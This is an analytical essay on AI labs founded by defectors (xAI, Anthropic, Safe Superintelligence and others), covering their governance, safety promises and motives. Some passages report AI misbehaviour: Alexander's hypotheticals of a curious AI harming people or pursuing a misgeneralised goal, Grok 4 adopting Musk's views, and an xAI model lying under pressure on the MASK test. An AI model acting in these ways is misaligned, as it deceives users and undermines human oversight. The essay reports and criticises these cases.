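The argument is more plausible if curiosity isn't the only safeguard. Musk told Carlson that the AI would also be "trained to care about humanity", according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*. There is also a good case for making an AI honest, because people can supervise it more easily if it truthfully reports its plans and mistakes. A model that learns to hide its beliefs about one subject might also hide them about others. But an AI can be curious about the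 world without being honest to people.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying flourishing people, it could learn enough and move on, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats. It might also decide that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones. Musk's own analogy has the same weakness, because although people have not exterminated chimpanzees, they have destroyed much of their habitat and experimented on them.

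Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Developers reward a model for behaving in certain ways, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that explores jungles and icy moons and passes every test of curiosity, but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it is easy to know everything about empty space. Every lab has this problem, but he thought xAI's plan made it worse because curiosity is harder to test in everyday office work than obedience, and a slightly wrong version of curiosity could be especially nasty.

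Alexander also thinks obedience is better because it lets people change their minds. If Musk told an obedient AI to be curious and it started dissecting people, he could order it to stop. He would also be choosing the goal of an AI built to be curious above all, but he could not take that choice back. Alexander found little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and noted that if it were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer dull moon rocks to people.

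He did sympathize with Musk's reluctance to give an AI the values of one group in San Francisco. The best reply to the fruit-fly objection is that xAI would also train its AI to care about humanity. But then people's safety depends on that care, and xAI has to work out how to instil it and who decides what it means, as every other lab does.

### Grok's record on truth

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, and connected it to Musk's social network, by then renamed X. Its main public failures since then include:

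- **February 2025:** Users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and xAI removed the instruction.
- **May 2025:** Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without permission, and started publishing them.
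- **July 2025:** Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users.
- **January 2026:** People used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The February instruction shaped Grok's answers to protect two political figures, which is the kind of thing Musk had accused OpenAI of. Even if an employee added it without asking, xAI had weak control over changes to a product used by millions. xAI published Grok's instructions afterwards, an improvement most rivals had not made.

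Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, sometimes looked up what Musk had said when a user asked for its opinion. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". A model that adopts its owner's opinions is not seeking the truth, even if nobody told it to adopt them. Grok 4 might have inferred that it should do so from information about who built it.

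xAI also set itself a numerical standard for honesty and then missed it. Researchers who use MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, ask it the same thing in two settings. In one example the model is playing a zoo's marketing assistant when a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If it says yes there, but no when asked neutrally, that counts as a lie. In August 2025 xAI promised to release only models that lied less than half the time on MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time.

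xAI replied that the model was meant for coding rather than general conversation and was less capable than Grok 4, so the risk was low. The promise contained no such exception, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out. The post also argues that MASK has little to do with whether an AI would try to seize power. That is a good reason for xAI to use other tests as well, but it doesn't excuse the score, because honesty was what Musk had said would set his AI apart.

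### Safety documents and outside criticism

xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", Futurism reported. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Both worked for competitors, and Barak insisted that his complaint was "not about competition", but anyone could check whether the document existed.

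About six weeks later xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) covering malicious use and loss of control. In the framework, xAI claimed that its security could keep a determined criminal group from stealing its models. The same day, reports emerged that xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of users' conversations public. A week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code.

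The company has since revised its framework. In the December 2025 version, xAI listed a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours it would test for. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) promised to fully assess its frontier models' risks at least once a year, with smaller tests in between where needed. Developers now release several major models a year, so some may get only the smaller tests before release.

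Outside reviewers think xAI is getting worse on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it fell from fourth place to seventh and was the only American company with a failing grade. Musk can't easily dismiss the institute as an enemy, because he once gave it $10 million and signed its 2023 pause letter.

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company, saying its leaders had targeted him for trying to put guardrails on Grok, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). So far this is only Kim's account of his dismissal.

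### From private company to part of SpaceX

Musk set xAI up as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up that status in May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

xAI merged with X in March 2025, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business at a valuation of $250 billion. By 28 March all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands for better models. Musk had told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, but in March he also wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits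 xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). The departures are evidence of bad management more than of a betrayed cause, since none of the co-founders is known to have left over safety.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so its AI business is now subject to stock market pressure, which Musk cited in 2023 as a reason to distrust Google and Microsoft. He holds 84% of SpaceX's votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That protects him from other shareholders, but it is far from giving every human a vote. It also gives him much more control than any one person has at Anthropic, whose founders share their vote.

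xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. It still develops Grok, though in November it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's video and image generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### Competition or control

OpenAI says Musk built a competitor because he wanted to control a leading AI lab and failed to get OpenAI. The 2017 emails support the claim that he wanted control. In February 2025 he tried again, leading a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board refused.

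When Musk launched xAI, he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. He argued that competition keeps companies honest and that no single company should dominate AI. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, he reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, takes this as proof that he bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It probably is, but the talk is weak evidence about whether he was also worried about human extinction, which a founder would be unlikely to discuss when motivating programmers.

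The pause letter is ambiguous as well. Someone who feared AI but expected the letter to fail might sign it and prepare to compete anyway, but someone starting late would also benefit if the leaders paused for six months.

Musk's motives show more clearly in choices where his fear of AI conflicted with his wish to win. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed, even though it would have applied to xAI. This is good evidence that his concern about danger is at least partly sincere. xAI has also released some older versions of Grok for anyone to download, which partly answers his complaint about closed AI. But when safety or shared control would have slowed xAI or limited his power over it, he usually chose speed and power. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, broke its own honesty limit within a week and dropped its public-benefit status.

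Those decisions badly weaken xAI's claim to be more trustworthy than OpenAI, whatever Musk's motives were. But they don't disprove what he said about OpenAI in February 2023, because his wish to control a lab has no bearing on how closed OpenAI had become or how much it depended on Microsoft.

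## Safe Superintelligence after the attempt to remove Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, voted for the dismissal and had written much of the case for it. By Monday he had publicly expressed regret for his part, and by Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to Altman's return. Seven months later Sutskever announced a new lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

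### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but didn't think it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said this in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, part of which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. After several directors left, he took his concerns to the independent directors Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They asked for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination".

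He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a second memo, which is not public, criticizing Greg Brockman.

The long memo contained less first-hand evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the company's safety review for new models, but he had not asked the colleague. He testified that checking with the people he named "didn't occur" to him. He said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he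 had not learned any facts that changed his view.

Sutskever did witness some of what the memo described. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, much as Dario Amodei had complained earlier. But the memo also covered Altman's handling of Amodei's demands for more power, which Sutskever thought were unfair. He faulted Altman for not rejecting them outright.

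Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him a reason to be lenient toward Altman, which makes his criticism more believable, although he also runs a competitor. Toner gave a similar account to the jury in May 2026. Fortune reported that she said the directors acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, rather than any single cause.

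### Why the dismissal failed

Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees not to "feel strongly either way". But nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned, and Sutskever signed it too. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that she was "definitely" not right in November 2023.

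That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who didn't know which side had proposed the merger, was "very unhappy" about it. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited by the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. So although he wanted Altman gone, he did not want the people who had already left over Altman to run OpenAI.

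The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote it. It lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Sutskever had played down the staff's power to leave in his 2017 argument with Musk, but in 2023 the employees used it to bring Altman back.

### The review and Altman's reply

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care" and apologized for that, but he did not concede that he had lied.

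The review doesn't clear Altman of dishonesty. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require dismissal. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders can't tell which of Sutskever's accusations the lawyers checked or what they concluded about each. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors overseeing the investigation, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but that he was too removed from it to judge.

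The public parts of the memo are mostly about lying and management, but later accounts often present the crisis as a fight about safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), for example, describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted to limit OpenAI's models and Altman wanted profit. The two may well have disagreed about this.

When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. That statement is hard to reconcile with his memo calling for Altman's dismissal, and may have been only politeness. Under oath, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". If that was why he left, SSI is closer to an ordinary spin-off than to a split caused by distrust.

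### The announcement, line by line

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The statement on the company's website is undated, but ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* quoted its main promises in the same words when the company launched.

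Safe Superintelligence's founding statement opens with a forecast, "Superintelligence is within reach", but gives no date. The founders then call building a safe one "the most important technical problem of our time". OpenAI's founders had worried mainly about who would own powerful AI when they started the lab in 2015, but Sutskever and his partners treated safety as an engineering problem to be solved by "scientific breakthroughs". If they were right, a lab needs excellent researchers more than it needs an elaborate governance structure. They did not mention a charity, independent trustees or a duty to help a rival.

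They call SSI the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it will go directly to superintelligence without selling weaker models on the way. It has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and they say its team, investors and business model are "aligned" to that goal. They also promise "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and a business model that keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

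These promises are an implicit criticism of OpenAI, though the founders name neither OpenAI nor Altman. Once OpenAI had taken investors' money, it needed revenue from products, which had launch dates and competitors. Every extra month of safety testing could cost OpenAI sales, and safety researchers had to compete with product teams for chips. Sutskever knew this from experience. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team he co-led, which studied how to control superintelligent AI. His co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned the same week he did and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

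A new chief executive at OpenAI would have faced the same commercial pressure. A lab with no products can test for another six months without losing sales. The announcement therefore expresses distrust of labs that sell products more than of Altman, and that distrust applies to Anthropic and Google as much as to OpenAI.

Sutskever's testimony gives a good reason not to rely on anyone's character, including his own, and suggests why he might prefer to change the incentives. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good with power, and that the choice will be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it "very hard" for a saint to reach that position.

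The founders gave their safety plan in one sentence, saying they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while making sure safety "always remains ahead", so that they could "scale in peace". These aims conflict whenever safety research moves more slowly than capabilities, and the founders would then have to hold capabilities back. "Always" makes this a strong promise, but they did not define "ahead" or say who would decide when safety had fallen behind. SSI could therefore break its promise without outsiders noticing, whereas Anthropic had published its promise to stop in enough detail for them to see when the company withdrew it.

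The rest is mostly recruitment. The founders offer engineers the chance to do their "life's work" on a small, "cracked" (exceptionally skilled) team in Palo Alto or Tel Aviv.

### What the design leaves open

SSI's founders promised to insulate the company only from short-term commercial pressure. Their investors will still want a return, which they can get only if SSI builds something valuable or is bought by another company. OpenAI can withhold a dangerous model and keep selling older ones, but if SSI built a superintelligence and doubted its safety, it would have nothing else to sell. Selling nothing before superintelligence therefore removes the pressure to release early models, but it may increase the pressure to release the superintelligence itself, which would be by far the most dangerous model.

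SSI's plan also cannot protect it from the pressure to race other labs. If its researchers thought that OpenAI or Anthropic was about to build superintelligence, they would have a reason to hurry even without customers.

There is a sound safety argument for the secrecy, since a lab that publishes nothing gives rivals no ideas to copy and no demonstration to match. But it also means that users can't find faults and outside researchers can't test the models. The law does little to make up for this. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a lab with no products presumably has no revenue.

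The public also doesn't know who could overrule Sutskever. SSI has not disclosed who holds its votes or whether its board includes anyone independent of him and the investors, so outsiders can't apply to SSI the test that he applied to Musk's plan in 2017.

### Two and a half years without a product

Investors did not seem to mind the lack of products. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, partly from NFDG, the investment firm that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Gross was then SSI's chief executive, so he was on both sides of the deal. In 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion, and its valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion, although it had not stated a business model. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even the investors had seen little of the research.

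SSI's restraint is a weaker costly signal than it first appears. Giving up revenue is usually expensive, but SSI became more than six times as valuable without earning any.

One of the new investors was Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Sutskever had left Google in 2015 to help start OpenAI as a counterweight to it, but ten years later SSI depended on Google for most of its chips.

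Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025 and went to work for Meta, which had reportedly tried and failed to buy the company. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. In a message to staff and investors reproduced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever said he was flattered by companies' interest in buying SSI but wanted to finish what it had started, and that it already had the people and computing power it needed. Turning Meta down is better evidence of his commitment than SSI's lack of products, because he could have taken the money. Gross's departure also matters, because he had promised a single-minded pursuit of safe superintelligence and left within about a year for a company with billions of users and a large advertising business.

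By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the straight shot. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the daily competition between labs, but that the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and it could be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work before then. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and compared it to aviation, where engineers have made aircraft safer by learning from crashes. Even on a straight shot, he said, SSI would release its system in stages.

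OpenAI has long defended its releases with a similar argument. If Sutskever accepts it, SSI faces the trade-off it was meant to avoid, because the products that would help the lab learn about real dangers would also bring customers, deadlines and rivals to beat.

On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia also invested an amount that Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict. The investment brought SSI's total funding to more than $7 billion, but its latest public valuation was still $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

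Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research. This is some evidence that the research is promising, since Nvidia employs people who can judge it. But Nvidia also profits when SSI buys its chips, and it did not say that it had examined whether the work was safe.

A month later Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI was already under the commercial pressure he had wanted to keep out. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first language model within days. In August, forecasters at FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 8%. No release was publicly known by early December.

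Globes also relayed speculation that SSI had built a model that keeps learning as people use it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If it is true, testing the model before release would not be enough, because the model could change afterwards. Sutskever has described the work only in general terms, telling reporters it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder.

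As far as anyone can tell, SSI has kept its promise not to chase product cycles, but it would look much the same from outside if its research had not worked yet. Outsiders cannot judge whether its safety work has stayed ahead of its capabilities, because SSI has published neither a model nor a safety test.

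## What the breakaways share, compared with departures that made no moral claim

The founders of all four breakaway labs thought someone else was unfit to build powerful AI, and all of them offered some protection against the fault they complained of.

| Lab | Whom the founders distrusted | Ground | Safeguard against the same fault | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Google and DeepMind, especially Larry Page and Demis Hassabis | Structure (one company might own AGI) and values (Page's supposed indifference to humanity) | A charity with no investors; from 2018, a promise to help a careful rival | Investors came in 2019, and OpenAI removed the cap on their profits in 2025. The charity still appoints the company's directors. OpenAI has never used the promise. |
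| Anthropic (2021) | Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders | Person (dishonesty) and structure (commercial pressure) | A trust that can elect most of the board; a promise to stop training if protections fell behind | The trust exists, though founders and employees together may be able to overrule it. Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026. |
| xAI (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google | Values (training AI "to lie") and structure (closed, profit-seeking companies) | A truth-seeking AI; public-benefit status; freedom from the stock market | xAI missed its own honesty standard and gave up its public-benefit status. It now belongs to a listed company. |
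| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Nobody by name; Sutskever had privately accused Altman of lying | Structure (labs that depend on selling products) | No products before superintelligence | Kept so far, though Sutskever has had doubts and some investors are reportedly impatient |

Safeguards that limited a lab's income or speed have mostly not lasted. OpenAI dropped its profit cap, and Anthropic its promise to stop, once these became serious constraints. Rules about who appoints the directors have survived longer, perhaps because they barely constrain a company until the directors object to something. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an exception so far because it has kept its limits, but its investors have been paying for its restraint. xAI is also an exception, because it gave up a legal status that would have constrained it little.

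The table can't show how much the moral accusation itself matters, so it helps to look at people who had similar grievances but did not build a company's public case on them.

### DeepMind, Thinking Machines and AMI Labs

DeepMind's founders shared some of the worries about Google that led to OpenAI, but tried to deal with them from inside the company. They negotiated for years for more independence, and one idea was to give DeepMind non-profit status. Google refused and ended the talks, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarizes 2021 reporting by Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal.

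Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg stayed. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had already moved to a job at Google, and left in 2022 to start another AI company. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind.

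If Hassabis had left in 2021, he could have told as good a founding story as any other founder, about a secretive ethics board, a failed negotiation and a parent company that wanted more revenue. He may have stayed because Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, or because he thought he could do more good there. Either way, wanting protection from an owner was not enough to make him leave.

Mira Murati had more first-hand evidence against Altman than most people, since she supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's long memo. She left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab the following February with several former colleagues. But she didn't present the company as the honest alternative to OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announced a model anyone can download and modify, describes the company's mission as building AI that "extends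 human will and judgment".

Murati is an imperfect example of a founder without a moral complaint. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she reflected on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks. But her criticism is of how the whole industry is set up, including her own company, so it doesn't amount to a claim that she is more trustworthy than Altman.

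In January 2026 three members of Mira Murati's founding team at Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". It also suggests that young labs struggle to get enough chips, and that Thinking Machines' unclear product plans may have frustrated people. Murati reportedly told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", and OpenAI replied that it did not share the concern.

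Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI from xAI, which had a much angrier founding story, so people may not return more easily to a company they never denounced. A moral founding story evidently does not hold a founding team together by itself either, since all of xAI's other co-founders except Musk have also left.

Yann LeCun's quarrel with Meta was mainly about science. He had started Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found a company, since named Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He thinks large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and he wants to build world models instead, which learn from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves. He told the Financial Times that the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence effort were "completely LLM-pilled" (Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann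 LeCun*). He also wanted to pursue uses that didn't interest Meta, such as jet engines and heavy industry.

LeCun could also have made a moral case for leaving. He told Heikkilä that the published test results for Llama 4, a Meta language model, "were fudged a little bit", and that his integrity as a scientist would not let him keep quiet about the limits of language models. He had joined Facebook on the condition that his lab's research be public. But he did not cite any of this as a reason Meta should not be allowed to build powerful AI, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he said Meta would be a partner of his new company. Within a month, according to Smith (2025), he was in talks with investors that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before its launch.

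### What would have kept them from leaving

One way to tell a moral breakaway from an ordinary one is to ask what the parent company could have offered to keep the founder. Meta could probably have kept LeCun by putting world models at the centre of its research, whoever was running the company. Dario Amodei has said his disagreement with OpenAI about safety would not have been enough to make him leave. He asked for a veto over products and a direct line to the board, which people want when they don't trust their superiors to keep their word.

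By this test, DeepMind's founders had a partly moral complaint, because they asked for a different legal structure rather than a different research plan. Sutskever is harder to classify, because he wanted Altman removed in 2023 but later cited a new vision as his reason for leaving.

The two kinds of founder also ask outsiders for different things. LeCun needs investors to believe that his technology will work, and if it doesn't, they will lose their money. A founder who says a rival can't be trusted with AGI is also asking the public to accept another competitor in a dangerous race. The public has to bear some of that risk without having agreed to it, and no successful product can prove that the founder will behave well once he has great power. So it is reasonable to ask the moral founder for safeguards that nobody would demand from LeCun on the strength of his founding story alone. (AMI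 Labs might still need them if its technology turned out to be dangerous.)

Founders' public statements are only a rough guide to whether they left over a moral disagreement. Anthropic said so little at first about its founders' quarrel with OpenAI that a reader of its early announcements might have grouped it with Thinking Machines. Murati may still say more about why she left OpenAI.

### How congregations split

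Church members who break away often accuse the people they leave of betraying a shared purpose, so their departures are a useful comparison. Dyck and Starke (1999), in *The formation of breakaway organizations*, analysed interviews from 11 congregations in which a group had left to form a new organization. *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996), an earlier article by the same researchers, found that 11 congregations had split mainly over governance and doctrine. Anthropic's founders fell out with OpenAI over similar questions about who could overrule Altman and what careful development required.

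Dyck and Starke divided the process into six stages, with five events that moved people from each stage to the next. Anthropic's history can be set beside them:

| Stage | Event that ends it | Nearest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative harmony | Someone introduces conflicting ideas | Amodei's first year or so, until the "countries plan" of autumn 2017 |
| Idea development | The ideas gain legitimacy | Executives look for large sums of outside money, and in March 2019 OpenAI creates a company that can take it |
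| Change | Alarm | Microsoft invests in 2019; Amodei warns colleagues that commercial pressure will probably override safety |
| Resistance | Views polarize | Sympathetic researchers gather around the Amodeis; by March 2020 executives are criticizing one another in written reviews |
| Intense conflict | The leavers justify going | Altman won't meet Amodei's conditions; Amodei writes his memo on "market" and "public-good" companies |
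| Exit | | The group leaves in December 2020 |

The events broadly fit the stages, but not in the right order. In 2017, Amodei was already alarmed enough to consider resigning, well before the change that is supposed to cause the alarm. The fight over Brockman's role in the language-model project has no place in the sequence, because it was more about control and credit than conflicting ideas. Stages this general would also fit many quarrels that end in a walkout, so the match is weak evidence that AI labs split for the same reasons as churches.

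The second part of the research is more useful because it covers three organizations that avoided a split. In these, a harmonizing event took the place of the polarizing one, and the process ended in what Dyck and Starke call "dissonant harmony", in which the group stays together without settling the disagreement.

OpenAI went through something like this at least twice. In 2018 Altman kept Amodei by promising that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which delayed the split by more than two years. In November 2023 nearly the whole staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board kept them by taking Altman back. Sutskever left six months later and Murati about four months after him. Both times the truce depended on Altman, whose honesty was part of the dispute, and this may be one reason neither lasted.

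DeepMind also ended up in dissonant harmony, but without an obvious harmonizing event, since Google refused. A parent company that pays all the bills may not need to reconcile with people who can't afford to leave. Regardless, three cases are too few to show that such an event keeps a group together.

The other foundings fit the stages poorly because none began with a large group leaving one organization together. SSI comes closest, but only one OpenAI colleague joined Sutskever on its founding team.

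### Both sides as the true heirs

Dyck and Starke describe the order in which a group falls apart, while the psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher focus more on what its members think they are arguing about. In studying the Italian Communist Party, they observed that members of a group expect to reach agreement but may disagree about what that agreement should be. A schism becomes possible when one faction thinks something expresses the group's identity and the other thinks it contradicts that identity. It is harder for people to stay in a group when they think a policy has turned it into a different group than when they only dislike the policy.

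The two psychologists later found a similar pattern in the Church of England's split over ordaining women as priests. Opponents who left thought the decision had broken with the Church's essential identity and that they were keeping its faith. Supporters thought ordaining women was true to that identity.

The argument over OpenAI's charter looks much the same, and both sides could quote the document. Amodei had helped to write it, and he tried to stop Microsoft from getting a power that could block the merge-and-assist clause. He thought the Microsoft deal endangered the organization's purpose. OpenAI's leaders thought the deal served that purpose, because the charter also said the lab had to be at the cutting edge, and it could not stay there without money. When Amodei left, OpenAI said he had "always shared our goal".

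In both of Sani and Reicher's cases, the people who stayed felt as faithful as the people who left. Amodei's conviction that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose may therefore be completely sincere and still be weak evidence that it had. Written promises are better evidence, and they make AI labs easier to judge than churches, because outsiders can check whether a profit cap exists. OpenAI did abandon several of its promises, most of them after Amodei had left.

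Musk also claims to be defending the original OpenAI, but he did not build xAI as an open, non-profit lab, as an heir would be expected to do. SSI's founders did not present themselves as anyone's heirs. LeCun, however, told colleagues he would "continue" the research programme he had pursued at Meta. He resembles the founders that Thompson and Chen describe, who left to keep working on ideas their employers were giving up. He can feel loyal to a research programme without accusing Meta of betraying anyone.

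### Disagreement without distrust

One explanation economists give for new companies is disagreement within existing ones, without betrayal or dishonesty. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, collected short histories of the leading spin-offs in the early American car industry, Silicon Valley semiconductors and lasers. Senior people had repeatedly left because they disagreed with their employer about technology or management. Roy Chapin and Howard Coffin, for instance, left the carmaker Olds in 1906 after its owners withdrew support for a four-cylinder car they had proposed. Conflicts over management helped cause eight of the 13 leading semiconductor spin-offs, including Intel and AMD.

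In their model, a company has to choose a strategy *x* without knowing the best one, *θ*. Its value is *v* = *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so it loses more the further its choice is from the best. Each manager forms an opinion of *θ* from imperfect information, and the company adopts an average of those opinions, weighted by influence. A manager leaves to start a company when the square of the gap between her preferred strategy and the company's reaches *k*, the cost of founding one. If she thinks the best strategy is 10 and the company has chosen 7, she believes the mistake costs it 9, and she will leave if she can found a company for 9 or less.

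Managers who shared all their information, and knew how reliable each of them was, would come to agree. To explain lasting disagreement, Klepper and Thompson assume that in some companies one manager is better informed than the others realize. Her colleagues give her views too little weight, so the disagreement persists and she may eventually leave.

Much of this fits the AI labs. Investors have made *k* small for well-known researchers, who can now raise a billion dollars or more before they have a product. This helps explain why SSI, Thinking Machines and AMI Labs all appeared within about two years, whatever their founders thought of anyone's character. The model also predicts more departures when a dissenter loses influence, as often happens after a takeover or a change of chief executive. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was not a takeover, but it strengthened the people who wanted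 products, and Amodei's group left less than 18 months later.

Successful companies tend to produce more spin-offs, and their spin-offs tend to do better. OpenAI resembles Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight employees founded in 1957 after falling out with their employer, and which later produced 24 spin-offs. The dissenters did not necessarily become more tolerant of dissent. Klepper and Thompson (2005) note that Intel, Fairchild's most famous spin-off, went to great lengths to harass employees who left to start their own firms.

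The theory leaves out dishonesty, which was Amodei's main complaint. Klepper and Thompson assume that managers report their beliefs accurately, and that they all want a more valuable company and disagree only about how to achieve it. If OpenAI's leaders did mislead Amodei, even agreeing on strategy would not have solved the problem, because he could not have relied on them to carry it out.

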